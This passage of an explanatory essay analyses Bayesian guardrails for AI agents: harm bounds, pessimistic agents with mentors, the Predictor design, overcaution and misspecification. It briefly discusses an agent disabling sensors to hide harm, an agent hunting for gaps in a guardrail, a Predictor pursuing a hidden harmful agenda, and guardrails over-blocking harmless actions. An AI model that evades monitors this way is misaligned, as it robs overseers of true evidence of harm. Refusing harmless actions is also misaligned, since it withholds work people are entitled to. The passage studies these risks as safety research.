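The bound for dependent observations does cover that case. It also suits a working agent better, because each action affects what the agent sees next. For this bound, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The corrosive theory's share of that combined weight is 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%, and the explosive theory's is 1%. The guardrail therefore excludes the explosive theory if α is 5% and keeps it if α is 0.5%.

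If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest harm probability in the set is never below the true one, at any time or for any action. To prove this, Bengio and colleagues follow the true theory's weight w. Suppose the next observation z has probability p*(z) under the true theory and p̄(z) under the average of all theories. Bayes' rule multiplies w by p*(z)/p̄(z), so it multiplies 1/w by p̄(z)/p*(z). If the true theory generates the observations, the expected new value of 1/w is

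Σ p*(z) · (1/w) · p̄(z)/p*(z) = (1/w) · Σ p̄(z) ≤ 1/w,

where the sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. So 1/w does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a probability of δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The true theory's weight therefore has at least a 1 − δ chance of never falling below δ times its prior weight, and a lower cut-off keeps that theory in the set.

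If the true theory has a prior weight of 10%, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.5%, which is low enough to keep the explosive theory. With an α of 5%, the guarantee would hold with less than 50% probability.

The condition is very demanding if the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length. A true theory only 20 bits long would have a prior of about one in a million, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about one in 20 million. The set could then contain a huge number of theories, and a single one that gives harm a high probability would be enough to block an action.

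### The price in false alarms

If the weights in the example are right, the explosive theory is false in 99 of every 100 such cases, so a guardrail that keeps it blocks 100 actions to prevent about one accident. That is worthwhile if an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a successful use of the additive is good. But averaging over the theories leads to the same decision, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 outweighs a gain of 1. If an accident is only 20 times as bad, the additive is worth using, but the guardrail still blocks it.

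Someone who trusts the weights and wants to minimize expected loss therefore gains nothing from the cautious theory. Its advantages are that it satisfies people who are averse to ambiguity and that it depends less on the weights. If the explosive theory's weight should have been 10% instead of 1%, correcting it would raise the average from 1% to 9%, but the cautious theory's answer would still be 90%.

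The guardrail might never stop raising some false alarms. If the explosive and inert theories disagree only about the new additive, data on other chemicals cannot change their relative weights. A system that only observes the world could still learn from experiments that people run, and it could rule out some theories by assuming, for example, that causes precede effects. Critics of the Scientist AI therefore go too far when they argue, on similar grounds, that such a system cannot learn which causal theory is true. But if nobody has tested the additive, the guardrail has to keep blocking the action until somebody does. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an unsolved problem.

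Keeping rival theories can also protect the evidence about harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. While the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so a low enough α is likely to keep both. If the theory about actual harm counts disabling the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the theory about recorded harm.

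### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on ten simulated slot machines. Each machine has ten features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. A machine's average reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards have a variance of 1 around that average. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and tends to choose machines with a high expected reward. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent's goal therefore conflicts with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might.

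Episodes lasted at most 25 plays and ended early if the guardrail blocked every machine. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail, at several limits on the acceptable probability of harm:

| Guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| The average of the theories | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits |
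| The cautious theory, α near 1 | Few blocked actions and frequent explosions |
| The cautious theory, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| The cautious theory, α near 0 | Almost every action blocked, few explosions and little reward |
| The rule for independent data | Similar to the cautious theory with a low α |

Even the true theory gave little protection at a limit of 10%, because 25 plays with a 10% risk each together have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

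The cautious theory had no clear advantage over averaging, although the conditions favoured both methods because the true theory was in the set and the problem was small enough for exact updating. The theorem guaranteed little. Each list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so with an α of 0.0001 the harm estimate was sure to be high enough about 90% of the time, and with an α above 0.001 there was no guarantee. In practice, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for machines with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave too low an estimate. The good overall rate came from less dangerous machines, for which an underestimate matters less.

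### An agent that plans for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent collects the theories with the highest weights until their total exceeds a fraction β, then uses maxmin to choose the plan whose worst-case expected reward under those theories is highest. In the additive example, when β is 95%, the agent considers only the inert and corrosive theories, which together have 99% of the weight. When β is 99.5%, it also considers the explosive theory.

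Such an agent would avoid anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. The agent asks for help when the mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero.

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened. For any such event E, consider a theory that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this theory fits the data exactly as well as the true theory, so its weight stays at a constant fraction c of the true theory's weight. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this theory into account, and any plan that starts with E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks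 the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the true theory's prior weight. With w = 10% and c = 1%, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 99.995%.

The theorem does not require anyone to describe E in advance or recognise it when it happens. The proof also does not assume that E is bad, so the agent would avoid unprecedented good events too, unless the mentor caused them first. The agent can still improve on the mentor's choices among familiar actions. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

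Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. The true theory would then start with more weight, so the guarantee would require less pessimism. The same step would permit a larger α in the guardrail. Both methods still require the true theory to be in the set, and Cohen and Hutter's agent can run only with very simple theories.

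### Epistemic caution

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neural network could approximate the posterior for a much wider range of questions. The network, called the Predictor, would estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Developers would first label the training data so that "the manufacturer said the additive is safe" counts as evidence of what the manufacturer said. "The additive is safe" would be a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor would have to estimate its probability.

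The Predictor can answer in a single pass or with help from a second network, the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the answer. With this help, the Predictor averages over whether the statements are true. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the additive reacts with steel", and the Predictor assigns it a 20% probability. If the chance of harm is 50% with the reaction and 1% without it, the answer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%. With many statements there are too many combinations to add up, so the system averages over a random sample. The training loss would reach zero only if every answer matched the exact posterior. The paper sets out requirements for this design but does not present a working system.

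*Epistemic caution* means, roughly, not being much more confident than the exact posterior. For a margin ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if

- it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior gives more than ρ, or
- it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior gives less than 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 1%, the Predictor would fail on the additive if it put the chance of harm below 0.5%, because the posterior probability of harm is slightly above 1%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of users' questions on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

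Despite the name, this definition does not involve a cautious theory. A Predictor that gives 1% for the additive passes the test. The guardrail in this design also uses averaged probabilities and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount.

The proof that the Predictor becomes cautious is short because it assumes most of the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough training, the Predictor's answers come arbitrarily close to the exact posterior on almost all questions. In every failure, the answer differs from the exact posterior by more than ρ/2, so failures must become rare. Bengio and colleagues do not work out how large the errors are when computation is limited. Until someone does, they recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large.

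Rare failures could still be disastrous. If one question in a million is about a catastrophic action, the Predictor could get all such questions wrong and have a failure rate of only one in a million. Bengio and colleagues would therefore give questions about harm a minimum weight in training. Even then, an agent that searches for actions the guardrail wrongly allows could make failures much more common, just as planning tends to find the errors in a world model.

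Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that works towards a harmful outcome. They argue that this is very unlikely because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and training never rewards that coordination. In one illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, but the illustration does, which may make coordinated errors look rarer than they are. For example, a Predictor without the theory that constant flattery harms vulnerable people could misjudge all 10,000 replies through ignorance alone.

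The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so a Predictor that reproduces a mistaken posterior could count as safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

### Missing, spurious and misweighted theories

Bengio divides the errors of an approximate posterior into three kinds. The additive example shows how differently they affect the answer, with an α of 0.5%:

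| Error | Example | Average | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.0% | 90% |
| Misweighted theory | The explosive theory gets a weight of 2% | 1.9% | 90% |
| Spurious theory | A false theory that predicts harm with 95% probability gets a weight of 5% | 5.7% | 95% |
| Missing theory | The explosive theory gets no weight | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Developers can estimate the errors in the weights from the training loss and widen the safety margins to match. A spurious theory may cause false alarms, but the true theory stays in the set. The system can also remove spurious theories by generating theories itself and checking them against the data.

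A missing theory is more dangerous because it makes both answers falsely reassuring. Besides the wider search during training described earlier, Bengio suggests drawing more theories when a hard question comes up, as a Go program searches further before a difficult move. The prior could also favour theories that humans have already published, since a bibliographic reference is a very short way to describe one.

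Bengio points out that if the system lacks a theory, it would lack it both when proposing actions and when checking them. A system without the explosive theory could not use it to plan an explosion. But it could cause one by accident, or fail to stop another agent that knows the theory.

### When every theory is false

If the set of theories includes no version of the true one, even the exact posterior will leave it out. This problem, called misspecification, is the main objection to the harm bounds, since both require the true theory to have some prior weight.

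Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the only theories are "60% heads" and "30% heads", with equal prior weights. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the data favour the 60% theory by a factor of

(0.6/0.3)⁹⁰ × (0.4/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²⁴.

Almost no epistemic uncertainty remains by the Bayesian measure, but the forecast is 60% when it should be 90%. If heads stands for harm, the cautious theory does not help, because no theory in the set gives harm a probability above 60%. The deployment gap would not reveal the mistake either, unless someone calculated it with a better set of theories.

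The posterior may never settle on one theory. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the theories are "60% heads" and "40% heads", each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 100 heads or tails gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one theory. As the tosses continue, the learner becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

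Larger sets of theories can fail in a less obvious way. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes an experiment in which a fair coin determined how each data point was generated. After heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. After tails, both were exactly zero. The theories were polynomials of every degree from 0, a flat line, to 50, and each assumed the same amount of noise at every x. That assumption was false, but the flat line at zero still gave the correct average of y for every x.

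As the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves, which predicted y badly, although many statisticians expect it to settle on the best theory available in such a case. The points at zero caused this, even though they lay exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left them out, Bayesian updating worked well. A weighted average of many complicated curves can imitate noise that varies from place to place, which no single curve in the set can do. The average therefore gave good probabilities for the outcomes, but the curves with the most weight were far from the truth.

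This suggests that averaging may sometimes work better under misspecification than a cautious theory, because the cautious theory is a single member of the set. Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to determine whether this also happens with real data.

### Defences against misspecification

One defence is to include more theories. Bengio would allow any computer program as a theory, and the 2026 design allows causal models written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. If the set of coin theories included every possible chance of heads, the 90% coin would not be a problem. But a larger set usually leaves less prior weight for the true theory, which requires a lower α and leads to more false alarms. A larger set also makes the posterior harder to compute. A complete and exactly correct theory of the world may be too long for any computer to use, so Bengio and colleagues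 hope to derive bounds that need only partial explanations.

Another defence is to check whether the favoured theory fits the data. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the chance of 90 or more heads in 100 tosses would be less than one in a billion, so anyone who checked would know something was wrong. But this check can only reveal errors about things people have already observed. A theory of chemistry might fit every past experiment and still be wrong about the new additive.

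Grünwald and van Ommen propose a correction called SafeBayes, which they loosely compare to a check of fit. It raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that with η = 0.4, for example, 100 observations count as 40. For each candidate η, the method predicts the observations in order, each with a theory drawn at random from the current posterior, and it picks the η with the lowest total loss. This penalizes a posterior spread over theories that disagree, which was the problem with the curves, and SafeBayes predicted much better than standard updating there. It would not help the forecaster with the 90% coin. That posterior is not spread out, so lowering η would not reduce the loss, and even with η = 0.4 the odds in favour of the 60% theory would be billions to one.

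The forecaster could also reserve some weight, say 1%, for "none of these", but must then decide what "none of these" predicts in order to update that weight. If it predicts heads half the time, it fits 90 heads in 100 tosses worse than the 60% theory and loses almost all its weight. If it treats every chance of heads as equally likely before the tosses, it beats the 60% theory by about ten million to one and forecasts 89% heads. This second version works very well, but only because it adds a theory for every possible chance of heads.

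A reserve that stays fixed regardless of the data avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't help distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. If "none of these" always has a weight of 1% and a harm probability of 50%, it adds half a percentage point to the estimated risk of every action, from watering a plant to testing an explosive, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% would block them all.

### A trial with hidden hazards

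Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test the theorem. Researchers would train many Predictors from independent random starts, group them by training loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The test would also not detect misspecification, because it measures accuracy against the posterior.

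A more direct test would use simulated worlds whose hazards the researchers know. They would train the system on data from before a hazard first causes harm, then have an agent propose both harmless and harmful actions. They could compare the cautious theory, the averaged probability, an ordinary network trained on the same data and a simple rule that blocks unfamiliar actions. They should set each method to block the same share of harmless actions, since otherwise the strictest would look the safest. If the cautious theory then prevented more harm than the averaged probability, that would justify the extra work it requires.

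The researchers would also need to vary the amount of computation and test an agent that searches for gaps in the guardrail. The most informative runs would leave the true theory out of the system's set of theories. If the remaining theories still gave enough warning of harm, misspecification would be less serious than the coin example suggests. If the system confidently approved harmful actions no matter how much computation it used, the harm bounds would offer little protection outside the simulation.

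A historical version could use real hazards. For example, researchers could train the system only on texts written before doctors discovered that a certain drug causes birth defects, then ask about that drug. The system would have to give birth defects enough probability to justify a test before pregnant women took the drug, but it would not have to predict them with confidence. It would also have to avoid giving the same warning about similar drugs that turned out to be safe.
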